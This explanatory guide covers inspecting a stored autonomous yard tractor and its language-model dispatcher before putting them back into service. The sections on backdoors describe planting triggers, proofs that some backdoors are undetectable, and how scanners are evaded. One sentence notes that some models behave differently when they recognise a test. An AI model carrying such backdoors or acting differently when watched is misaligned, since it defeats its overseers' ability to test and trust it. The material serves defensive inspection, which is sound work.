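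This is a good model for inspecting other machines because it tests whether a part works rather than judging it by its looks. The tractor's inspector can turn the steering linkage, wheel bearings and cooling fans by hand, but corrosion may go unseen in places nobody can reach. Inspectors at the Palisades nuclear station, for example, found cracking in steam generator tubes after the station had stood idle.

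Stored aircraft also had trouble with their airspeed sensors, which use small open tubes called pitot probes. Airbus' *Preparing for a Safe Return to the Skies* reports 15 rejected takeoffs or turn-backs since March 2020 due to unreliable airspeed readings. Foreign objects in the probes' air lines caused 14 of them, and at least 11 happened on the first flight after parking or storage. Over the previous two years, Airbus had received about one report a month of a probe blocked on the ground.

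*Contamination of Air Data Systems During Aircraft Parking and / or Storage* (2021), from the European regulator EASA, describes insect nests and other objects that blocked probes even with the covers on, sometimes in several systems at once. It also reports contamination in aircraft parked for less than 12 hours. Airbus requires mechanics to flush the air lines after more than a month of parking, whether or not the probes were covered.

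EASA also recommended that pilots compare their airspeed indicators during the takeoff run and stop if the readings differ. This comparison catches a single blocked probe, but it could miss two that insects have blocked in the same way. The same problem arises if the tractor compares two lidar units whose windows have both clouded in the sun.

With the power off, the inspector can clean the lidar windows, clear any openings and check for bent camera brackets. Drift is harder to find because a pressure sensor that reads 10% high looks the same as a good one. It will need a comparison with a trusted gauge once it has power, so the inspector should list every sensor that needs such a test and what to compare it with.

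### How many failures to expect

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how many parts have failed in storage. If a part fails at a constant rate λ, the probability that it has failed after time *t* is

P = 1 − exp(−λt)

Suppose that λ is 2 failures per million hours, an invented figure, and that the tractor has stood for 18 months, or 13,140 hours. Then λt is 0.000002 × 13,140 = 0.0263, and P is 2.6%. Most owners would accept that risk for one part. But if the tractor has 50 such parts, and they fail independently, the probability that all 50 still work is exp(−50 × 0.0263) = 27%, so the probability that at least one has failed is 73%. The average number of failed parts is 1.3.

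An inspection reduces this figure for the parts it covers. If the inspector tests 40 of the 50 parts and finds and repairs every failed part among them, the chance of a failure among the remaining ten is 23%.

The formula assumes that every part worked at the start of the period. The tractor's service log ends four months before storage began, so the last evidence that the parts worked is 22 months old. At the same failure rate, extending the period to 22 months raises the chance of at least one failure from 73% to 80%.

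The assumption of a constant failure rate is more doubtful. It implies that a working part is no more likely to fail in the eighteenth month of storage than in the first. That is reasonable for random defects in electronics, but not for corrosion, drying seals or a battery that is running down, which do little harm at first and then a lot. With a constant rate, doubling the storage time to three years roughly doubles the chance that a given part has failed, from 2.6% to 5.1%. If the expected damage grows with the cube of time instead, the same doubling raises the chance to 19%. An owner who extrapolates from machines stored for a few months could therefore greatly underestimate the risk of failure.

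The parts' failures are also not independent, because all 50 stood in the same yard. If a single flood or hard frost determines whether they all fail, the chance of at least one failure could be as low as 2.6%, but all 50 would fail together. This matters most for backups. The probability that two brake sensors have both failed is 0.07% if they fail independently, but it could be as high as 2.6%, nearly 40 times greater, if the same damp gets into both.

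The real λ for a part left outdoors is usually unknown, so neither 73% nor 80% is a reliable forecast. But the calculation still shows that an owner can't assume the tractor is probably fine just because each part probably is. The inspector should expect to find something broken and start with the parts whose failure could hurt someone.

### Copying the storage before the first boot

Switching on a computer changes what is stored in it. The operating system writes new log entries within seconds, and may repair files that were open when the power went off. Many systems also delete logs older than a set age. After 18 months, every old entry may be past that limit, so a clean-up job could erase the record of the tractor's last week at work. If the computer's clock battery has died, the new entries may have the wrong date.

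Booting can also set off old tasks, because some schedulers run jobs they missed while the machine was off soon after it starts. On the tractor, these jobs might include installing an update, uploading a report to the old depot or deleting the dispatcher's old notes.

The inspector should remove the drive and connect it to a separate computer through a *write blocker*, a device that lets the computer read the drive but not change it. The computer copies every block, including those the file system lists as empty, because they may still hold deleted files. It then calculates a *hash* of the drive and another of the copy. A hash is a short value computed from the data that will almost certainly differ if even one bit differs, so matching hashes show that the copy is faithful. The inspector then makes a second copy, seals the original away, and does all further work on the copies.

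Several things can spoil this procedure:

- A solid-state drive may erase deleted data on its own as soon as it has power, and a write blocker can't prevent that.
- The maker may have soldered the storage to the circuit board, in which case a specialist has to read the chips directly or start the computer from other software.
- If the maker encrypted the drive with a key held in another chip on the tractor, the copy may be unreadable without that chip, so the inspector should keep the original board.

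Flash memory, which solid-state drives use, also loses data when left without power, because the electrical charge that stores each bit slowly leaks away. The industry body JEDEC requires a consumer drive to keep its data without power for one year at 30 °C, and a data-centre drive for three months at 40 °C (Intel, 2012). These minimums apply to drives that have reached their rated write limit, and less worn drives keep data longer.

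Most of the difference between the two requirements comes from temperature. Intel gives a formula for how much heat speeds up the main kind of charge loss. Applied to either requirement, the formula implies that a fully worn drive keeps its data for about four years at 20 °C, two years at 25 °C, one year at 30 °C and three months at 40 °C. By this estimate, the tractor's drive should have kept its data for 18 months at a steady 25 °C but might not have at 30 °C. A sealed box on a parked vehicle gets much hotter than the air on summer days, and most of the charge loss happens on those days. The estimate is rough because a second kind of charge loss hardly depends on temperature.

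IBM's *Potential for SSD data loss after extended shutdown* warns that SSDs left unpowered for long periods may fail as well as lose data, and advises owners to run a system for at least two weeks after it has been off for two months. Dell's *Data Retention Occur with SSD or Nvme Drives* explains that a drive refreshes its memory cells only while it has power. The sealed original will therefore keep losing charge in its evidence bag, so the inspector should copy the drive early and not rely on the original as a permanent archive.

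Matching hashes show only that the copy matches what the drive held on the day of copying. Charge leaking from the drive's memory cells may have corrupted files before then, and a damaged model file could change how the tractor drives. The inspector should keep the list of blocks that the drive could not read, so that whoever examines the software can identify the affected files.

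## Checking the software and the learned model before they run

Whoever examines the software should open the inspector's copy of the drive on a separate computer that isn't connected to the tractor or any network. If a program does something harmful there, the buyer will at worst have to wipe that computer. The first checks only read files. The examiner runs the model last, on recorded images, and sends its outputs only to a log.

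### Comparing each file with a signed record

A software maker can sign a list of the hashes of all the files in a release. A *digital signature* is a value that the maker computes with a secret key and anyone can check with the matching public key. The examiner checks the signature, then hashes each file on the copy and compares the results with the list. The list and the public key must come from outside the tractor, because anyone who replaced a file on the drive could also have replaced a list or key stored there.

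If some files match one release and the rest match the next, an update probably stopped halfway. The version label in the cab wouldn't show this. Files that aren't on the list need the most attention because they include anything the old operator added, such as a retrained driving model. The dispatcher's notes and task queue won't be on the list either, because they changed every working day, and the buyer has to deal with them separately.

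A match proves only that the file is the one the maker signed. The maker may have signed a release with a dangerous fault and withdrawn it while the tractor was in storage, or an employee may have tampered with the model before anyone signed it. The examiner should therefore ask whether the maker has recalled the release. The drive doesn't hold the small programs inside the cameras and the battery controller, so the examiner can't check those until the cameras and controller have power.

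If the manufacturer has gone out of business, the examiner could compare the drive with one from another tractor of the same type. If the two drives match, it's less likely that somebody tampered with this particular tractor, but both may have the same fault.

### Finding out where the model came from

The examiner also needs to know who trained the model, on what data, and which earlier model they started from. Developers often *fine-tune* an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Their own statements about a model's origins are weak evidence. Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Its field for naming a model's parent is optional, unverified and often empty, according to *modelDNA* (2026).

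The model's parameters, or weights, are better evidence. If the maker supplies its original model, the examiner can subtract one set of weights from the other. If there is no difference, the model was not retrained. Small differences suggest that the old operator fine-tuned the maker's model. If the two sets look unrelated, somebody probably installed a different model. According to *modelDNA*, at least ten recent papers describe signs of a model's ancestry that survive fine-tuning and compression.

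Access to the outputs can be enough to test whether a language model such as the dispatcher is related to another model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes an earlier test that compares the similarity of two models' next-word predictions with the similarity found between models known to be unrelated. The test can show that two models are related but not which one came first.

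None of these methods reveals what the model learned from the extra training. To find out that the old operator retrained it in a yard with yellow kerbs, the examiner would have to locate the training images on the drive or talk to someone who was there.

### Opening a model file safely

Some model files can run code as soon as a program loads them. The best-known example is *pickle*, a format for saving data in the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the data, and an attacker can add other instructions. *Beyond F1* (2026) points out that Python's documentation warns about this. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has a restricted loading mode that accepts little besides weights.

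The restricted mode rejects some models that people use. *PickleBall* (2025) examined 1,426 Hugging Face repositories with pickled models and found that 219 (15%) had models the mode would reject. If this happens, asking the supplier for the model in a format that stores only numbers, such as safetensors, or converting the file on a disposable computer is safer than switching the restriction off. Malware scanners for model files also help, but *PickleBall* describes ways to get past them.

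### Listing flaws published since the shutdown

While the tractor stood in the yard, researchers kept finding security flaws in its software and announcing them publicly, where attackers can read about them too. The examiner should list every component and its version, including the libraries inside larger programs, and search public vulnerability databases for flaws announced since the last update. That update may have been much more than 18 months ago if the old operator had stopped installing updates before it went bankrupt.

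Flaws in anything that accepts data from a network or a radio matter most. The buyer should install the fixes before the tractor connects to anything, and compare the new files with the signed list for the new release. If nobody maintains a component any more, the buyer can either replace it or keep it off the network permanently.

### Finding certificates that expired in storage

A *certificate* is a digital document used to verify the identity of a computer or program until a set date. Many systems reject connections from a machine whose certificate has expired, so a system may be unable to connect to anything after storage, even if its software is sound.

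OKD is free software that runs a group of computers as a single cluster. In its documentation, *Graceful cluster shutdown* tells administrators to expect a clean restart only until a year after installation, when the certificates expire. If somebody shuts a cluster down eleven months after installation, it may have only one month left to restart cleanly.

In some older releases, a running cluster replaces one essential certificate after 292 days, according to a bug report to Red Hat, which sells a commercial version of the software. If somebody installs a cluster, switches it off on the third day and leaves it off past day 365, the cluster never replaces the certificate and is hard to recover. Another report to Red Hat says that customers who restarted within the year wrongly assumed they wouldn't need to do anything by hand, although other certificates may have expired sooner.

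When the cluster restarts, its computers request new certificates, which an administrator may have to approve. OKD's instructions are to open each request first and check that it names a machine that belongs in the cluster. An administrator who approves all the requests at once to get the cluster running could let in an intruder's computer.

The tractor's examiner can read the certificates' expiry dates from the copied files without running anything. Setting the clock back or turning off the check to get past an expired certificate would also make the tractor accept other certificates that should no longer be valid. If the tractor's clock battery has failed, it may reject a new certificate as not yet valid. The buyer should renew certificates only after deciding which permissions the tractor should keep, because renewal can restore its access to other systems.

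### What a few wrong bits can do

Charge leaking from the drive can flip individual bits in the model file. If the examiner has a trusted hash of the file, any flip will cause a mismatch, and the remedy is a fresh copy from the maker. Without a trusted hash, the examiner has to consider how much damage a few flipped bits could do, which depends mostly on which bits flipped.

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number in a form of scientific notation, with one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the digits. Flipping the last digit bit changes a weight by less than 0.1%. Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655.

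*GPUHammer* (2025) showed on image classifiers that the damage from a flipped bit depends on which bit it is. The researchers flipped bits in a graphics card's memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. One flipped exponent bit cut accuracy from 80% to under 0.5%, while flips in the bits that store a number's digits had almost no effect. That drop was the worst of 50 attempts on different weights, so it shows what a persistent attacker can do rather than what a random flip usually does.

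Random errors usually do much less damage. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials that each flipped about 200,000 of a small language model's stored bits at random, or 3 in every 10,000. Most trials left the model close to normal, but 26 (5.2%) ended in catastrophic failure. A drive with only a handful of corrupted bits is in far better condition than the model was in these trials.

Most of the danger from corrupted bits lies in a small part of the model. Compressed models store most weights in a few bits each and keep a small number of values at high precision. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) found that a random flip in one of the high-precision values nearly always disturbed more of the network than a flip elsewhere, and that wider disturbance was associated with larger losses of performance. *SANAI* (2026) found that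 the damage in an image classifier was concentrated in the top 1% of weights. Adding error-correcting data to the layers that held those weights, about a quarter of the model, kept accuracy at 95% even with 6% of the bits flipped. Operators could add the same protection before storing a model.

A model's size also affects how much damage flipped bits do. In the attacks described in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025), 5,000 flipped bits reduced a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to 4.8% accuracy, while one with 70 billion still scored 58.4%. A driving model that runs on a tractor's own computer is likely to be small. An examiner with no trusted hash can at least search the file for weights thousands of times larger than their neighbours.

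### Why a clean test cannot rule out a backdoor

Bit errors are accidents, and a badly damaged model usually does badly on an ordinary test. Backdoors are harder to find because somebody designed them to pass one. If a trigger is present in a fraction *p* of inputs, the probability of meeting it at least once in *n* random tests is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a trigger is present in one input per million, 100,000 random tests have a 9.5% chance of including it at least once. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3 million tests, and somebody would still have to notice that the output was wrong. An attacker can also choose a pattern that never turns up by accident, such as a particular sticker on a trailer door, and then no number of random tests will find it.

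High accuracy on normal inputs is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. In *CIS-BA* (2025), object detectors with a backdoor lost at most 0.9% on a standard test without the trigger. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in models that control robots, where a small visual trigger can redirect the robot partway through a long task. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, which matters later when deciding how much autonomy to return.

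### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases no practical test can detect a backdoor. Its most general method can add a backdoor to any classifier, using the same kind of digital signature that protects the maker's file list. The attacker adds a hidden check on fine details of the input, such as the last digits of the amount on a loan application. If these details form a valid signature, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before.

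Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so a tester who can only try inputs and look at outputs has no feasible way to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the signatures, and the security of signed software updates depends on the same assumption. A tester who can read the weights might still notice the added signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that these backdoors can persist through further training with the usual method.

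They also constructed a backdoor that stays hidden from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Detecting the tampering would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. However, the proof covers only simple networks with one hidden layer. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) also point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that in one version of the backdoor, people without the key can manipulate the model more effectively than the key's owner can.

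Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for deep networks. Their backdoored models are statistically so close to honest ones that no test can reliably tell them apart, however much computing power it uses. The key is a particular change that can be made to any input while barely altering the output, which could help an attacker hide something from a detector. The proof has three conditions:

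- The first layer consists of fixed random numbers that compress the input.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences by too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

Camera images satisfy the last condition, but a typical driving model fails the first, because training changes its first layer.

These theorems rule out a scanner that can certify every possible network as clean, but they don't show that the tractor's model could contain such a backdoor. The risk also depends on what the attacker could do. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, notes that the proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights. An attacker who can only add bad examples to the training data needs the network to learn the trigger, and Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that an examiner with the weights can reconstruct any trigger a network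 can learn this way.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that adds numbers but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks it to add the two answers, so that *u* cancels out. All three questions involve random numbers, so it doesn't matter if the program is wrong about *x* + *y* itself. Each question has a 15% chance of a wrong answer, so at least 55% of attempts are right, and a majority vote over many attempts is almost always right.

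The trick works because addition has a known structure. Goldwasser and colleagues proved similar results for tasks where the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, and for some yes-or-no questions, such as those a shallow decision tree can answer. These conditions concern the task, so an attacker who controls the model can't break them. Nobody knows such a formula for determining from an image's pixels whether a person is standing behind a trailer, so the method can't clean the tractor's driving model.

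### What current scanners find

Scanners can still catch many backdoors, and the best one depends on the type of model. For language models like the dispatcher, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that prompts the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, which often include the trigger. The scanner then checks whether suspicious phrases dominate the model's attention and make its output unusually predictable. Khilar's method doesn't run the suspect model, but subtracts a trusted original's weights from its weights and looks for words on which the difference acts unusually strongly, compared with a few clean fine-tuned models.

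The closest match for the driving model is a scanner for object detectors, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*. It runs the detector on clean images, counts how often each type of object appears among the detector's preliminary predictions, and compares these counts with the training data. Planting a backdoor tends to shift the counts even when no trigger is present.

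The error rates for Microsoft's scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

| Scanner | Models tested | Backdoors found | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Language models, 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41, all with a fixed response | 0 of 13 |
| Khilar | Two small language models, about 360 million parameters each | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | 0 of 6, in a version that adjusts for scale |
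| Wang and colleagues | 288 object detectors of two types | 83% to 100%, depending on the attack | 0% to 5.6% |

These results are good, but the tests were small and fairly easy. With no false alarms among 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 20%. Wang and colleagues chose the alarm threshold that worked best on the same models they were testing. On 18 further combinations of attack and detector, their scanner averaged 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scanner also requires a count of how often each type of object appeared in the training data, and the tractor's old operator left no such record.

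Scanners often fail on backdoors unlike those their designers had in mind. An older object-detector scanner found none of the backdoors in Wang and colleagues' main tests, because it was built for triggers that turn one particular kind of object into another. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which covers a research programme run for the US intelligence agencies, describes four scanners that had perfect scores on language models whose backdoors nearly always worked. On models with less reliable backdoors, the worst of the four did about as well as guessing. When Khilar trained backdoored models to evade the weight-reading method, the method found none of the triggers, though the backdoors worked as well as before.

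The signs a scanner looks for can also be rare. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 freely sampled outputs was related to the planted backdoor.

Some poisoning has no trigger phrase. For example, a poisoned dispatcher might recommend the same haulage firm every time it summarises a booking. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, look for such poisoning by comparing a fine-tuned model with its original on 141 kinds of task. They take the three tasks on which the models' predictions differ most and search for phrases that recur only in the fine-tuned model's answers. Across 216 poisoned models, the detection score was higher when the poisoning worked more reliably. The method needs the original model, and the poisoned task must be among the 141.

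A clean scan is still useful evidence. Suppose the buyer thinks there is a 1% chance of a backdoor, and a scanner finds 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. A clean result reduces the chance to about 0.13%, and an alarm raises it to only 15%. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate or replace the model, but not to accuse the old operator of sabotage. If the attacker knew which scanner the buyer would use, a clean result is much weaker evidence.

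### The same model at a different depot

An unaltered model can still perform worse than it used to because its surroundings have changed. Reese and colleagues found that models often learn accidental shortcuts from their training data, such as always associating cows with grass. The tractor's model may have learned that people appear near the canteen door, a pattern that held at the old depot but doesn't help at the new one.

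New objects cause errors even without a shortcut. Suppose the model misses 1% of ordinary trailers and 20% of low flatbed trailers. At the old depot, 1% of trailers were flatbeds, so it missed 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 20% = 1.2% of trailers overall. At the new depot, 30% are flatbeds, so it misses 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%. The overall miss rate is more than five times as high, although the model file and its miss rate for each type of trailer are unchanged.

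The interfaces to connected systems may also have changed. If the booking system now gives trailer lengths in feet instead of metres, the dispatcher may accept the numbers without an error and send a long trailer to a short bay. The examiner should compare the current documentation of every connected system with the version the tractor's software expects, then replay sample messages on the separate computer.

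To measure the loss, the buyer needs fresh images from the new depot. The tractor can't collect them yet, but someone can mount the same type of camera at the same height on an ordinary truck and drive around the depot at different times of day. People then label the images, and the examiner runs the model on them. Suppose the model misses 30 of 500 people (6%) in the new images and 10 of 500 (2%) in old test images found on the storage drive. The loss is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 6.4 points.

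This interval is valid only if the 500 sightings are independent. If the images come from one afternoon's video of the same ten workers, the real uncertainty is much larger. The examiner should also break the results down by lighting, weather and type of object, because a model with a good average can still miss almost everybody in the rain.

### Keeping, retraining or replacing the model

Keeping the old model is reasonable if it matches a signed release that the maker still supports, somebody can account for its training, and it does well on the fresh images. Retraining makes sense for a model with a known history that does badly at the new site. Retraining is a poor remedy for a suspected backdoor. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without harming normal performance remains an unsolved problem. If nobody can account for the model, the buyer should replace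 it. The buyer will still have to trust the new model's supplier, but will be able to question them.

Suppose the tractor's driving model isn't on the maker's signed list, but its weights are close to those of the maker's model. The old operator evidently retrained it and left no record of how. The buyer shouldn't keep it, because it misses 6% of people at the new depot. The buyer shouldn't retrain it either, since any new training would build on whatever the old operator did.

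The better choice is to install the maker's current signed release and run it on the same images. If that model also does badly, the buyer can retrain it on pictures from the new depot, test it on different pictures, and record the data and the retrained model's hash. If the maker has closed, the buyer needs another supplier whose model works with these cameras in these positions, and may not find one.

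The dispatcher is easier to replace, because a current language model from a known supplier can probably do the same job after some testing. But the old dispatcher's notes, task queue and credentials are stored outside the model file, so a new dispatcher would start with all of them.

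## Clearing old memory, unfinished tasks and live credentials

The dispatcher's notes, task queue and credentials could all be intact and still lead to a harmful action, because the world around the tractor has changed. Under Wu and colleagues' compatibility condition, a saved state fits the present world only if its security-relevant judgements and assumptions still hold. Matching hashes can't show whether those judgements and assumptions hold.

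### Five ways a restored agent goes wrong

Wu and colleagues describe five kinds of failure and measured how often each one occurred.

| Failure | Example | Share of 1,735 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the agent's state is missing | An agent records that it has checked a settings file. After a crash its memory returns, but the system rebuilds the file from an old template, and the agent installs a file that nobody checked. | 67.2% |
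| Saved parts contradict each other | An agent repairs a program and records that the tests passed. Recovery brings back that record together with the unrepaired program. | 28.2% |
| Saved state no longer matches the outside world | An agent is about to forward mail from a test mailbox. By the time it resumes, the mail service has a real mailbox selected, and the agent forwards that one instead. | 11.4% |
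| Replay takes a different path | A random selection of tests finds a defect, but the agent fails before recording it. After the restart, a new selection misses the defect and the agent releases the program. | 67.7% |
| The agent has no record of something it did | The agent that paid the same invoice twice. | 2.3% |

To get these figures, the researchers took 347 recorded runs of test tasks, such as repairing software or querying a database, and carried out each task in five agent frameworks (programs that run an agent and save its checkpoints). In each of the 1,735 resulting runs, they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint and let the agent continue. AI agents analyzed the runs, and a manual check found that 98.7% of the failures they reported were real. The shares add up to more than 100% because one run could show several failures.

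The figures depend heavily on the tasks. Unrecorded actions were rare mainly because few of the tests involved actions outside the computer that would matter if repeated. A dispatcher that books haulage firms routinely takes such actions.

One of the five frameworks saves a whole virtual computer, including its working memory and running programs. Neither of the first two failures occurred in any of its runs, but the other three did. A complete copy of the tractor's drive should therefore help with missing and contradictory state, but not with anything outside the tractor. The copy would still lack whatever was in the computer's working memory when the power went off. A restart can also lose other agents. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) quotes a warning about this from the documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent that can lead a team of others. Resuming a session restores the lead agent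 but not its teammates, so the lead may message agents that no longer exist.

Vague wording makes the mismatch with the outside world more likely. In the saved states, Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases whose meaning depended on when or where the agent read them, including "now" 222 times and "here" 39 times. If the tractor's notes include "the gate here sticks", the dispatcher could apply that to a working gate at the new depot.

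Whether an action happened is often the hardest thing to establish. An agent that stops between acting and recording may leave an action with no record if it acts first, or a record of something it never did if it records first. Wu and colleagues built 96 small workflows that sent payments, sent messages or changed resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the record. Acting first led to a repeated or skipped action in 90 of them, and recording first did so in 93. The tractor's queue may therefore list a finished job as "pending" or a job that never started as "done".

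### Repeated actions and reused approvals

Banks and other online services have a standard defence against repeated requests, which is to give each request a unique reference and ignore a second one with the same reference. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this fails with a language model, which writes the request afresh after a restart and may give it a new reference. In tests with a simulated bank, all ten restored agents made a duplicate payment, while none of the ten that ran without a restore did. The tests were small and used a single model, but the researchers also found reports of repeated actions or similar problems in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed.

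The double payment that Wu and colleagues produced had a similar cause. The framework treated the payment and the receipt check as one step and saved its progress only after the whole step. The payment went through but the receipt check failed, so the agent had no record of having paid. The payment also carried no fixed reference that the payment service could have used to detect the duplicate.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also let it reuse a single-use approval. Zheng and colleagues restored an agent to a point just after a manager had given it one. A service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again in both trials, but a service that kept a list of used approvals rejected every attempt. The buyer can't fix this on the tractor, because the service has to keep the list.

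They propose keeping a log, outside the agent, of every action it can't undo. After a restart, a second language model would compare each new request with the log. If the request had the same purpose as an earlier one, the agent would get the old result back without acting again. If it differed, the software would block it until someone explicitly started a new branch of work. The researchers haven't built this yet and acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a request. An abandoned system is also unlikely to have such a log.

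*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) attributes failures in resumed programs to the frameworks as well as the models. Khan lists six properties that a resumed program should have, such as continuing from the last recorded point, never repeating a completed action, and using each approval only once. Khan tested five frameworks without a language model, so a model's unpredictability can't explain the failures. LangGraph, a popular framework, kept track of completed work across a planned pause but repeated some of it after a sudden crash. CrewAI repeated completed work, contrary to its documentation. No two frameworks behaved alike, so an owner can't infer what one will do from experience with another.

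Khan also had several processes resume the same paused task at once. In 36 of 40 test settings, every process carried out the action, although a person had approved it only once. The same thing happened in all ten trials with processes on two separate machines. Khan's fix makes each process claim the approval in a shared record before acting, and only one claim succeeds. The tractor's buyer faces the same risk because there are now at least three copies of the dispatcher's memory: the sealed original and the inspector's two copies. Nobody should run more than one of them with a live connection.

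*Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* proposes that an agent should need fresh permission to resume, covering both the saved state it starts from and the action it takes next. For example, an approved document may still be sound, but sending it again is unacceptable when nobody knows whether the first copy arrived. Refusing to continue counts as a correct outcome. In the paper's tests on files, an agent could start from a rejected version, repair it and finish the task, so checking only the finished work would have missed the bad choice. The researchers supplied the rules for what was acceptable, and an owner would have to write their own.

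If the dispatcher is started and asked to find its own mistakes, it may fail to fix many of them. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested something close to this. The study collected 129 points at which an agent had just made an error during ordinary test tasks. It then had 12 models continue from those points with varying amounts of help, for a total of 5,760 runs. The best model fully recovered in 16% of its runs without help and 27% with repair guidance. In one set of tasks, 40 of the 84 runs that completed the task left the original error in place, including some duplicate payments.

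Those rates partly reflect errors that nobody could have fixed. With guidance, GPT-6.1-sol recovered from 13 of 18 customer-service errors that had a known fix. A strong model can therefore help with repairs once a person has worked out what went wrong, but the buyer shouldn't rely on the dispatcher to diagnose the error.

### Reading the date and ignoring it

An agent may check the date and still treat an expired task as current. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* In one scenario, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May, returns to the same conversation on 5 June, and asks how to plan the evening. Across 940 responses from five models, the agents reliably looked up the date when nobody had supplied it. Some noted in their reasoning that the appointment had passed, yet many still told the user to prepare for it.

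The error disappeared when ordinary software compared the two dates and gave the model the result, that the appointment was in the past. But models that stopped treating the appointment as upcoming often made a different mistake and treated it as attended. A dispatcher could likewise go from treating an old job as due to treating it as finished, with no evidence for either.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) found that a general reminder about elapsed time had little or no effect on how well models decided whether to look something up again after a delay. Even with a timestamp on every message, none of the 18 models tested scored above 65% for agreement with human judgement, where guessing scores 50%. These are 2025 models and newer ones may do better, though Su and colleagues found related failures in November 2026. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and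 colleagues, 2026) reports that models also often accept outdated assumptions in users' questions.

Old notes are a problem even when the right information is available. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, let agents read files and then changed the files. Three models answered 15 to 24 of 40 questions correctly with no help, and 23 to 31 when alerted that a file had changed. All three answered all 40 correctly when software linked each remembered passage to its source and refreshed or removed it after a change. That worked because the software could detect every change to the files, but it can't detect that someone has left a haulage firm. Still, the results suggest that a warning at the top of the dispatcher's notes would be a poor substitute for removing them.

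### The disused code at Knight Capital

Old instructions can do just as much damage in software with no language model. Knight Capital stopped using Power Peg, a function in its trading software, in 2003 but never deleted it. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how the function came back into use.

Power Peg was a function in a router that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. The function counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the program without testing whether Power Peg could still stop.

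In July 2012, Knight updated its order router for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would open on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, where the flag still activated Power Peg. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the work.

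From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. The eighth server then began sending orders without stopping. While processing 212 customer orders, the router sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes and traded more than 397 million shares. Trying to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, and the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight lost more than $460 million.

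Knight traded every day, but one function in its system had been dormant for nine years. During that time the firm changed the code around the function and the meaning of the flag that controlled it. The tractor's booking system could have changed in the same way, for instance by reusing an old "bay free" code to mean "bay closed". Knight tried to repair the problem by going back to an earlier version. That is often a sensible reaction to a bad update, but here the earlier version contained the fault.

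The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the disaster. Deleting Power Peg in 2003 would have been even safer. Knight had also had a warning about stale data in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check for that mistake, but still had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data.

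### An outdated plan in the AWS outage

Even a recent instruction can cause trouble if it is out of date. In October 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, had a major outage after one of its programs applied an outdated plan for the DNS records of its DynamoDB database service. DNS is the internet's directory, which converts names into numerical addresses.

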